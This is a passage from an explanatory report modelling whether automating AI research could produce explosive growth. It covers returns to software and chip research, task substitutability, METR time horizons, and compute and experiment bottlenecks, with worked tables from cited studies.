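Suppose r is 0.8 and computing power grows 1.3 log points a year, the rate Ho and Whitfill used for growth in compute spending. If software did not add to research effort, it would grow 1.04 log points a year. With the feedback, its growth rate approaches 5.2. If λ is 1 and the growth rate starts at 1.1, it reaches about 4 within two years. If r is 0.5, the feedback only raises software growth from 0.65 to 1.3 log points a year. Feedback therefore multiplies the effect of growing computing power, even when the feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

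### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

Computing power would not keep growing at a fixed rate if AI also designed better chips and made the economy rich enough to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both effects, with separate research sectors for software, chips and general technology. Progress in each sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research.

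The amount of AI labour in such an economy depends on how much money goes into chips, how much computing power each dollar buys and how efficient the software is. We can find out whether growth accelerates by supposing that AI labour rises by 1% and following the effects around the loops. In each sector, f is the share of tasks that AI does.

- **Production of goods and services.** Output eventually rises by fY per cent, which pays for fY per cent more chips.
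- **Software research.** Effort rises by fS per cent, and software efficiency eventually rises by fS × rS per cent.
- **Chip research.** Computing power per dollar eventually rises by fH × rH per cent.
- **General research.** TFP eventually rises by fA × rA per cent. Output rises by more than that, because a richer economy also builds more machines and buildings. To get the full effect, divide by labour's share of national income.

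Growth becomes explosive if the original 1% comes back as more than 1%:

fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(labour share) > 1

Davidson and colleagues put the returns to research at 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research, and the labour share at 0.6. The values for chips and general research match those implied by Bloom and colleagues' β values of 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the American economy.

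| Sector | Contribution if AI does every task | Share of tasks needed if AI works only in this sector |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | 1 | more than 100% |
| Software research | 1 | more than 100% |
| Chip research | 5 | 20% |
| General research | 0.53 | more than 100% |
| All four together | 7.53 | 13% of the tasks in each |

If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive once that share passes 1/7.53, or about 13%. The threshold is this low mainly because chip research contributes two thirds of the 7.53 total. Chip research alone could make growth explosive, while software research alone would only just reach the threshold.

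The result changes if AI automates some sectors more than others. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026, AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. If AI did 26% of the tasks in all software research, that sector would contribute 0.26. To make up the remaining 0.74, AI would have to do about 11% of the tasks in each of the other three sectors.

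### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. The simulation reached infinity within six years. In the condition above, software contributes 1, chips 0.25, goods and services 0.05 and general research 0.03, for a total of 1.33.

With the software estimate of 1, fully automated software research would by itself sustain growth at a constant rate. The entire margin above the threshold comes from the 5% automation elsewhere, and three quarters of that margin comes from chips. An explosion that seems to start with software therefore depends heavily on better chips reaching data centres. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually require years of construction and manufacturing, whereas developers can deploy better software almost immediately.

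The result holds under moderate changes to the estimates. With full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, the total stays above 1 as long as the returns to software research exceed 0.67. Most published central estimates are higher, but the rate of progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured implies a value of 0.65, which is slightly too low. The returns to chip research matter more for the 13% threshold. Bloom and colleagues' count of only Intel's research implies returns of 2.6 instead of 5, which would raise the threshold to about 20%.

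The date depends on further assumptions, including the investment rates that determine how quickly higher output turns into more chips and other capital. Lower investment would delay the explosion but wouldn't change the condition for it, which doesn't include investment rates. The simulation also raises automation to its new level all at once. The six years start after that jump, so they exclude the time developers would need to automate the last and hardest parts of software research. An explosion would also take much longer if the total were only slightly above 1 instead of the simulated 1.33, so the six-year forecast doesn't apply at the 13% threshold.

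### The assumption that tasks can replace one another

The condition multiplies each return by a fixed share of tasks, which is correct only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1. In that case, rapid progress in a few tasks can make up for a lack of progress in the rest. If AI does 5% of the tasks in chip research, a 1,000-fold increase in AI labour raises total effort by 41%, and a million-fold increase doubles it. Total effort can grow without limit, even though people still do the other 95% of the tasks at their old speed.

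With σ at 0.5, no amount of AI labour in those tasks could raise total effort by more than about 5%. The sectors with 5% automation would soon stop contributing to the loop, and the margin of 0.33 would disappear. Software research would be unaffected, since AI does all of its tasks. The outcome would then depend on whether the returns to software research alone are above 1, which the estimate of exactly 1 doesn't settle.

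Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling on research effort is twice the starting level if AI does half the tasks, ten times if it does 90% and 100 times if it does 99%. If the share left to people halved every year, the ceiling would double every year, and research effort could keep growing.

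This reply requires automation to keep advancing in every sector the explosion relies on, whereas in the six-year simulation automation jumps once. The result also then depends on how fast automation advances, and there is little evidence about that. Chan and colleagues report that no data exist on which tasks will remain difficult to automate or how much those tasks would hold back progress.

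## Allowing for research tasks that still need people

If AI does only some research tasks, the tasks left to people can limit total research output. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) models this problem, and later forecasts of AI research have adapted its model. In the model, research consists of many tasks, such as finding earlier studies, running experiments and analysing data. Machines do a share α of the tasks, and people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1.

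### The ceiling on research

Suppose 100 researchers do every task themselves, and machines then take over half the tasks and can do any amount of work on them. The total still has a limit, but the limit is higher than before for two reasons. The automated half no longer holds anything back, and all 100 researchers can move to the other half, which gives each remaining task twice as many people. As a multiple of what the people could do without machines, the ceiling is

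(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

| σ | Half the tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

The previous section gave lower ceilings because it kept people in their old tasks. With σ at 0.5 and half the tasks automated, unlimited machine work doubles the total, and moving researchers from the automated tasks to the remaining ones doubles it again.

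The ceiling depends at least as much on σ as on the share of tasks, and σ has the least evidence behind it. Tadepalli reports that no one has estimated how well AI labour substitutes for human researchers across research tasks. Models of AI-driven growth assume values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy. One of them, Epoch AI's GATE model, uses 0.61 with a range of 0.17 to 0.83. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the ceiling over that range varies from 16 to about 760,000.

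### Partial, gradual and full automation

A single round of automation raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, as long as β is above 0. In the economy from the earlier sections, β is 3.1, λ is 1 and research effort grows 4% a year. If machines take over half the research tasks and σ is 0.5, research effort eventually reaches four times what it would otherwise have been. Technology ends up 56% more advanced than without automation, and its growth rate returns to 1.3% a year.

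Automation that never stops has a lasting effect. Suppose machines take over a fixed percentage, a, of the remaining tasks every year. The same researchers then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and the ceiling rises by a/(1−σ) per cent a year. If machine work grows fast enough for research to follow the ceiling, the long-run growth rate is

g = λ(n + a/(1−σ))/β

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. In the same economy, automating 2% of the remaining tasks each year adds 4 points to the growth of effort and doubles technology growth to 2.6%. Growth could continue even if the number of researchers stopped rising.

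If machines do every research task, the outcome depends on β. Aghion, Jones and Jones assume that a richer economy buys more research machines, so research effort rises with technology. If λ is 1 and β is below 1, output then becomes infinite at a finite date. AI might lower β by mastering more existing knowledge than any person can. But if ideas are getting harder to find because the best ones are already taken, AI would face the same difficulty, because it wouldn't change which ideas are there to find.

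These results assume that σ is below 1. If σ were exactly 1, a single round of automation would raise growth permanently. If σ were above 1, machines could replace researchers altogether, and growth could explode without any further automation. Aghion, Jones and Jones cite this as one reason to treat σ below 1 as the natural case.

### The running example with a tenth of the tasks left to people

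In the running example with an r of 1.2, software efficiency becomes infinite after about 5.5 years if AI does all the research. Now suppose people still do 10% of the tasks, and every task gets the same amount of work at the start. As before, software initially improves threefold a year.

| Years | AI does every task | People keep 10%, σ = 0.5 | People keep 10%, σ = 0.61 | People's 10% halves whenever A doubles |
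|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 120 | 18 | 24 | 72 |
| 5 | 3 million | 48 | 89 | 60,000 |
| 5.5 | infinite | 58 | 113 | 4.6 million |

If people keep a fixed 10% of research tasks, there is no explosion. With σ at 0.5, growth speeds up very slightly for six months and then slows, and by 5.5 years software is improving only 1.4-fold a year. A 58-fold gain is still large, but it is in the range the example produced with an r of 0.8 and no human tasks.

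In the last column, AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough that people never limit the total. The equation still reaches infinity, about six months later than with full automation. It would also reach infinity with slower automation, as long as the human share shrinks by more than 25% each time efficiency doubles if σ is 0.5, or by more than 20% if σ is 0.61.

### How much a better machine is worth

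Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2019 chapter with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, applies the model to research budgets in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He holds spending fixed instead of the number of researchers. The ceiling formula stays the same, except that (1−α) becomes the share of today's spending that goes to tasks people will still do. People now account for about two thirds of research spending, and machines, buildings and materials for the rest.

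With σ at 0.5, the limits on how much faster research could go are:

| What AI achieves | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| Unlimited productivity at half of today's non-human tasks | 1.44-fold |
| Unlimited productivity at all of today's non-human tasks | 2.25-fold |
| The same, plus a quarter of today's human tasks | 4-fold |
| The same, plus 90% of today's human tasks | 225-fold |

The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. For a tenfold speed-up, AI has to take over at least about half of today's human tasks, and at that threshold it would have to be infinitely productive. At 60%, machines need to become 100 times as productive, and at 80%, only 10 times. Fields such as pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, could pass the threshold much sooner than drug development.

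These numbers are also sensitive to σ. With σ at 0.61, the last two limits would be about 6-fold and 1,000-fold, and a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over only about 40% of human tasks. Jones prefers 0.5 because a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor found roughly that value for the median of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The study looked at how people's contributions combine in teams, so it is indirect evidence about machines. Jones also points to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold made one important task in drug design vastly more productive without speeding up drug design as a whole very much.

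### Capability and efficiency

Jones's calculations compare research before and after a given improvement in AI. Tadepalli also accounts for research improving AI in turn, and asks whether progress can keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. Tadepalli's model splits AI progress into capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) and efficiency (the amount of work a unit of computing power does on those tasks). Doing the same task better counts as efficiency.

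Neither kind of progress is enough alone. The human tasks still limit research if only efficiency improves. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks, so a company with 100 researchers and AI labour worth another 900 can never do more than 1,000 researchers' worth of work, even if its AI can do almost everything.

For the acceleration to sustain itself, two ratios must both be above 1:

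efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1−σ) × growth of research effort)

The efficiency returns are the returns to research, r, applied to the cost of running AI. The capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles each time cumulative research doubles. AI never has to take over the last human task, because the human share can keep shrinking without reaching zero.

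### From task lengths to a share of tasks

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the share that AI can do from its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures it on tasks in software and AI research. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and weights tasks by length, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task.

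The remaining step is to find out how much work consists of very long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that the share of work in tasks above a given length falls by the same fraction each time that length doubles. That fraction is 1 − 2^(−k), where k, the tail index, describes how quickly long tasks become rarer. With a k of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining work. If 40% of research hours go into tasks longer than eight hours, raising the horizon from 8 to 16 hours leaves people with 16% of research hours.

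The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 log points a year. Better software accounts for 46% of that growth, and larger training runs for the rest, which a fixed stock of chips would rule out. With research staff growing 0.86 log points a year and σ at 0.61, the results are:

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

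AI appears to be taking over tasks more than fast enough, while efficiency barely meets the threshold. The ranges are wide, from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency.

### Why 49% is not a probability

Progress exploded in 49% of Tadepalli's simulated draws. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. In 7%, only efficiency improved fast enough, and in the remaining 7%, neither did. The rate of efficiency progress contributes more to the uncertainty about the outcome than the other five inputs together, as discussed in the section on software returns.

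The 49% depends on ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. For example, every σ between 0 and 0.83 is equally likely in the simulation, because no measurement shows that one value is more likely than another. Tadepalli also chose the weights for four estimates of efficiency progress, giving half to the estimate based on falling prices of open-weight models and a sixth to each of the others.

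One of the other estimates, 0.09 log points a year, comes from Gundlach and colleagues' retraining experiments and leaves out inventions like the Transformer. Dropping it and keeping the other weights in the same proportions would raise the efficiency returns to 1.26. Counting computing power for experiments as part of research effort would instead lower them to 0.80. Either change is defensible, and each would move the share of explosive draws well away from one half.

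### How reliable is the capability estimate?

The tail index of 1.31 comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including shorter tasks lowers it to 0.73 with a two-hour cut-off and 0.52 with a one-hour cut-off. Combined with different values of σ, these give the following capability returns:

| σ | k = 0.52 | k = 0.73 | k = 1.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
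| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.61 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.45 |

Capability falls short only if both k and σ are well below Tadepalli's main values, so the conclusion is fairly robust to an error in either one alone. But the longest task with a measured human time took 18.5 hours, so the data don't cover projects that take weeks or months. METR's tasks are also a test suite, not a sample of AI researchers' everyday work.

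Measurements of the time horizon are weakest for long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the suite has few long tasks and that their human completion times are more often guesses. But the capability ratio uses only the horizon's growth, which is more reliable than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possibility is untested.

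A more basic question is whether each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Growth in horizons since 2023 includes that easy stretch and may therefore overstate how quickly AI is taking over longer tasks.

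### Tasks that are hard to score

METR can score most of its tasks automatically, but much research work can't be scored that way. For example, it may take months to find out whether a research direction was the right choice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models on the results.

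METR has begun to test judgement directly. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI sometimes beat human experts at predicting which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. So AI has some research judgement, but its time horizon on coding tasks is a poor measure of it.

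If AI never acquired the judgement for 5% of research work, the human share would stop shrinking at 5%, and no growth in the time horizon could sustain an explosion. The ceiling would still be about 70 times the human-only level if σ is 0.3 and 2,200 times if σ is 0.61, so a very large burst of progress would still be possible.

The model has the opposite bias if AI becomes much better than people at such tasks. It treats better work as equivalent to more work, so it leaves out any explosion that depends on AI having better research ideas than any human.

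### What newer figures would change

METR's November 2026 update found that some AI capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. The table below shows what would happen if the time horizon doubled every three months instead of every 131 days. It also shows the effect of using the cost estimates from the section on software returns. Each row leaves Tadepalli's other inputs unchanged. The efficiency returns are higher than the values of r in that section because Tadepalli divides by staff growth alone.

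| Change | Capability returns | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's main estimate | 3.45 | 1.07 |
| Time horizon doubles every three months | 5.0 | 1.07 |
| Cost of a given score falls 8.7-fold a year, hardware removed | 3.45 | 2.5 |
| Same, for scores first reached two years ago (3.2-fold) | 3.45 | 1.3 |
| Same, with a larger allowance for hardware (1.8-fold) | 3.45 | 0.7 |

A faster time horizon makes little difference, because the lower of the two ratios determines whether progress keeps accelerating. The cost figures could support either outcome. An 8.7-fold fall in price would put efficiency far above the threshold, but part of that fall probably reflects shrinking profit margins. On the most cautious reading of the same price data, efficiency is well below 1, and progress would eventually slow however many tasks AI learned to do.

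## Allowing for the computing power and time that experiments take

Even if AI did every research task, a laboratory would still need computing power to test its ideas. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change to a model's design will help, so they train models with and without the change and compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and that experiments used the other 90%.

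Better software lets a fixed stock of chips run more AI researchers, but not necessarily more experiments. Whether progress can keep accelerating then depends on how well the extra researchers can make up for scarce experiments, for example by choosing them more carefully or learning more from small ones. Tadepalli leaves this problem out, so the 49% share of explosive draws does not account for it.

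### Three conditions for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, divide research effort into labour L, which includes the work of AI systems, and computing power for experiments K. They combine the two with the bakery formula, giving computing power a weight of γ:

R = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here σ measures how easily thinking replaces experiments, not how easily one research task replaces another. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI can do everything a human researcher can and that the number of chips stays fixed. L then grows with software efficiency A, while K doesn't grow. The condition for explosive growth depends on σ:

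| σ | Condition | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1−γ)λ > β | r above 1/(1−γ) |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | ideas get easier to find |

If σ is above 1, labour can replace experiments, and research effort eventually grows in proportion to A, so the condition is the same as without a computing limit.

If σ is exactly 1, effort has no ceiling, but 1% more labour raises it by only (1−γ)%. If γ is two thirds, r has to exceed 3.

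If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling set by the experiments, however many AI researchers are added. With effort nearly constant, growth can accelerate only if β is negative. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, because it would mean that human researchers alone could have produced an explosion.

### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. As in the bakery example, they could infer σ from how much a company responds when relative prices change. If wages double relative to the price of computing power, computing power per employee rises by a factor of 2^σ, which is 1.4 if σ is 0.5 and 4 if σ is 2.

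When Whitfill and Wu counted raw computing power, they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make labour and computing power good substitutes. They then counted experiments near the size of each company's largest models, since small tests may not show what works at full scale. This lowered the estimate to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

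The same purchases can support both results. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company keeps its staff constant but uses 100 times as much computing power, both for research and for its largest model.

- **Raw computing power.** The price fell tenfold and the company bought 100 times as much, so σ is 2.
- **Near-frontier experiments.** Each one takes 100 times the computing power at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The company still runs the same number, so σ is 0.

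### How far to trust the two estimates

The data are weakest on how much computing power went into research. The news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as for training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company and year. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that spending on computing was nine times as high for experiments as for final training runs, although the two figures may be based on different definitions of training.

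The method relies on changes in the ratio, so an error of the same factor every year does not affect the estimates of σ, but an error that varies over time does. In the invented example, if computing power for research had risen only 30-fold, the two values of σ would have been about 1.5 and 0.5.

The constant ratio is a bigger problem for the second estimate. It implies that each company could always run the same number of near-frontier experiments, so the input that is supposed to be the bottleneck never changes in the data. Computing power for training also appears on both sides of the regression, which partly explains why it accounts for 98% of the variation. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

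The first estimate of σ falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of computing prices. Whitfill and Wu call their results qualitatively similar across these checks, but a σ of 0.89 would make labour and computing power complements rather than substitutes. They also point out that controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed σ if raw computing power were the right measure. The change in σ is therefore evidence against the first version, but it doesn't prove the second.

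Both versions also have problems because the headcounts include staff who don't do research and many of the wages come from sources such as job advertisements. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and say it is still unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments.

### The argument over the ceiling

Because there is so little direct evidence, forecasters have borrowed values of σ from other industries. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It argues that a value this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Of the software fields it compares, AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, both about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter. Epoch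 AI also notes that earlier automation of programming and laboratory work brought only modest gains. But it describes all this evidence as low-quality and doesn't rule out a σ of 1 or more.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the bottleneck is weaker. He asks how fast software could improve if a laboratory had unlimited superintelligent researchers but only today's chips. When ρ is negative, the formula above limits research effort to γ^(1/ρ) times today's level. If λ is 1, the initial pace of progress is limited to the same multiple.

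| ρ | σ | Ceiling if γ = ½ | Ceiling if γ = ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 15 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |

Forethought gives the two inputs equal weights and reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. The manufacturing estimate implies that progress could never be more than about six times as fast as today. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because unlimited researchers could have much better ideas, run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every stage of development. It concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. A ρ of −0.2 implies a ceiling of about 30.

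This conclusion depends heavily on the weights. The last column uses a weight of two thirds for computing power, in line with Ho and Whitfill's estimate of its share of research spending. With that weight, the ceiling at a ρ of −0.2 is only 7.6, and a ceiling of 30 requires a ρ of about −0.12.

Forethought has other reasons to distrust the manufacturing figures. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. They also tend to cover short periods, and companies with more time can reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. They measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers compared a company staffed by its median researchers with one staffed by its best. Their median guess was that the second would progress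 six times as fast.

The history of computing power also counts against a low σ. A low σ limits how much adding either computing power or staff can achieve while the other stays fixed. Computing power for AI research has grown far faster than staff since the early 2010s. If the two were poor substitutes, companies should have run short of researchers and spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips. Instead, spending on computing power has grown faster than staff.

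That argument works against a bottleneck in raw computing power, but not against one in near-frontier experiments, because the number of those may have changed little. Forethought replies that the number has fallen, since the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, and that progress still hasn't slowed. But the number can stay constant within a company. If a company always spends half as much on experiments as on its largest model, it can afford 50 tests at 1% of the model's size, whether the model costs $1 million or $100 million.

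Another reason to doubt a strict limit is that it would require an odd coincidence. A company with OpenAI's chips but staff who thought a tenth as fast would surely make slower progress, so faster thinking would have to stop helping at exactly the speed of today's staff. The coincidence is less odd if companies already hire until staff and experiments are roughly in balance.

Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of a software explosion despite these bottlenecks. It defines an explosion as software gains, within a year and without more hardware, equivalent to using at least 100,000 times as much computing power for training.

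### The running example with fixed computing power

The running example has an r of 1.2 and so far no limit on experiments. The middle case, with a σ of 1 and a γ of two thirds, reduces the effective r to a third of that, or 0.4. Software then grows at

growth rate of A = 1.1 × A^(−0.5)

The table compares this case with Whitfill and Wu's two results, with the second rounded to 0. All three assume that better software does not reduce the computing power experiments need.

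| Years | No computing limit | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 120 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 3 million | 22 | 14 | 7.9 |
| 5.5 | infinite | 28 | 16 | 8.7 |

In the middle case, software improves about 16-fold in the 5.5 years that the unconstrained equation takes to reach infinity. By then, the software is improving only 1.3-fold a year.

A σ above 1 makes an explosion possible, but not necessarily fast. With a σ of 2.58, the equation still reaches infinity, but only after about 23 years. Growth first slows to about 1.6-fold a year because the extra labour takes time to outweigh the fixed computing power.

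Ho and Whitfill apply the same correction to their own estimates of r. Dividing by three lowers their central figure for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and only the very top of its range stays above 1. But Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2, from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, already allows for computing bottlenecks, so dividing it by three would count them twice.

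Davidson and Houlden also expect that when AI takes over, progress will jump to between 2 and 32 times its 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8. The middle case allows an eightfold jump, but it would take 512 times as much labour. If the running example started with that jump, software would improve 29-fold in the first year and about 640-fold in 5.5 years, even though growth would slow throughout.

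### If better software makes experiments cheaper

If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. Forethought argues that this undermines the objection, which treats experiments as a fixed input.

Suppose each 1% rise in A makes experiments e% cheaper. In the middle case, the effective returns become

effective r = r × (⅓ + ⅔e)

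If e is 1, labour and experiments grow at the same rate, and the effective r is back at 1.2 whatever the value of σ. If σ is 1, an e of 0.5 gives an effective r of 0.8, and e has to exceed 0.75 for the running example to explode. If σ is below 1, the slower-growing experiments eventually determine the pace, so e has to exceed 0.83.

The size of e depends on which experiments researchers need. If they need experiments on models with a fixed level of ability, e could be close to 1. If they need experiments that use a fixed fraction of the computing power of the largest training run, e is 0, because better software doesn't change how many of those experiments the chips can run. A laboratory could stop improving its largest model for a while and test ideas at that level of ability with less and less computing power, but the results might not carry over to more capable models.

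### Waiting for results

More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but even unlimited chips wouldn't remove the delay when one experiment depends on the result of another. Suppose each round of research takes a month and improves efficiency by 10%. Twelve rounds would improve it 3.1-fold in a year, about the starting pace of the running example. Extra researchers could raise that pace only by shortening the rounds or increasing the gain from each one.

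The duplication parameter λ doesn't capture this limit, because it slows progress without setting a maximum speed.

Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative equation by Philip Trammell that has one. It treats the current level of software and research effort as complements, so that extra effort achieves little until the software catches up. A simple equation of this kind, with ρ at −1 and R equal to A at the start, is

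dA/dt = 1.1 × 2/(1/A + 1/R)

Software initially improves threefold a year, as in the running example. Ten times as many researchers would multiply the growth rate by 1.8, and unlimited researchers would only double it, so software would improve ninefold a year. However, Ho and Whitfill note that this type of equation is harder to estimate.

Research rounds could also get shorter. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI could keep speeding them up. But Ord notes that rounds differ greatly in length. Rewriting the software tools around a model takes seconds, improving the main training process takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines takes decades. The shortest rounds affect only a small part of AI development, so the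 gains from speeding them up would probably run out quickly if nothing else improved.

Ord therefore thinks it plausible that growth will speed up while AI shortens the rounds, then settle at a fast exponential rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally slow as software approaches its limits.

### Experiments that could measure the bottleneck

Company records can't easily show how much computing power matters, because companies may give more of it to their best researchers and most promising projects. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each one improves the software. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, small experiments can replace large ones.

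Gundlach and colleagues found that most efficiency gains depend on scale, which suggests that a small test can badly underestimate a method's value. But Ho and Whitfill warn that a full-scale test needs enough computing power to train a leading model, and few organisations could run one.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed trials that randomly vary the amounts of labour and computing power among the data they wanted from AI companies. Because such trials are expensive, the group suggested using AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

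A doubling may be too small a change to reveal much. With a λ of 1, a γ of two thirds and fixed computing power, the pace of progress would rise by these factors:

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 10-fold | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.5 | 10 | 174 |

No manager could reliably tell a 20% gain from a 30% one, but a tenfold increase in labour would make the three cases easy to tell apart. A company can't easily hire ten times as many researchers for a trial, but it could give some teams ten times as many AI agents while keeping their computing power for experiments fixed.

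## Allowing for limits on chips, electricity and physical trials

The running example has so far kept the stock of chips fixed, but companies keep building data centres. In the model, physical limits cap the growth rate of computing power and set a minimum time for each round of building or testing.

### How growing computing power drives software

Take the middle case from the previous section, where r is 1.2, labour and experiments have a σ of 1, and computing power has a weight of two thirds. Now let all computing power grow at a common rate gK, whether it runs experiments or AI researchers. Experiments then grow at gK. AI researchers grow at gK + gA, where gA is the growth rate of software efficiency, because there are more chips and each chip does more work. Research effort grows at

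⅔gK + ⅓(gK + gA) = gK + ⅓gA

On a balanced growth path, software grows r times as fast as effort:

gA = 1.2(gK + ⅓gA), which gives gA = 2gK

If computing power triples every year, software improves ninefold every year. If hardware growth slows from 1.3 to 0.3 log points a year, software growth falls from 2.6 to 0.6 log points a year, or from about 13-fold to 1.8-fold. Half of that fall happens within eight months.

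| Years | gK = 0 | gK = 0.3 | gK = 0.92 | gK = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 14 | 96 | 460 |
| 5 | 14 | 55 | 3,500 | 80,000 |

None of these paths reaches infinity, but hardware growth makes a more than thousandfold difference after five years. The factor of 2 depends on the other parameters. It falls to 1.1 if r is 0.8 and rises to 3 if labour and computing power have equal weights. If σ is below 1, experiments eventually limit the pace of progress and the factor drops to 1.2.

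A minimum building time matters most when everything else is fast. Suppose an industry's factories can add b times their own capacity each year, and new capacity opens after a delay of τ years. Its growth rate g then satisfies

g = b e^(−gτ)

because the capacity that opens today comes from the smaller industry of τ years ago. With a b of 0.69 and no delay, the industry doubles every year. A two-year delay stretches that to two years. If robots then built ten times as fast but the delay stayed, the doubling time would fall to about eight and a half months. Without the delay it would be five weeks.

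### Where growth in computing power comes from

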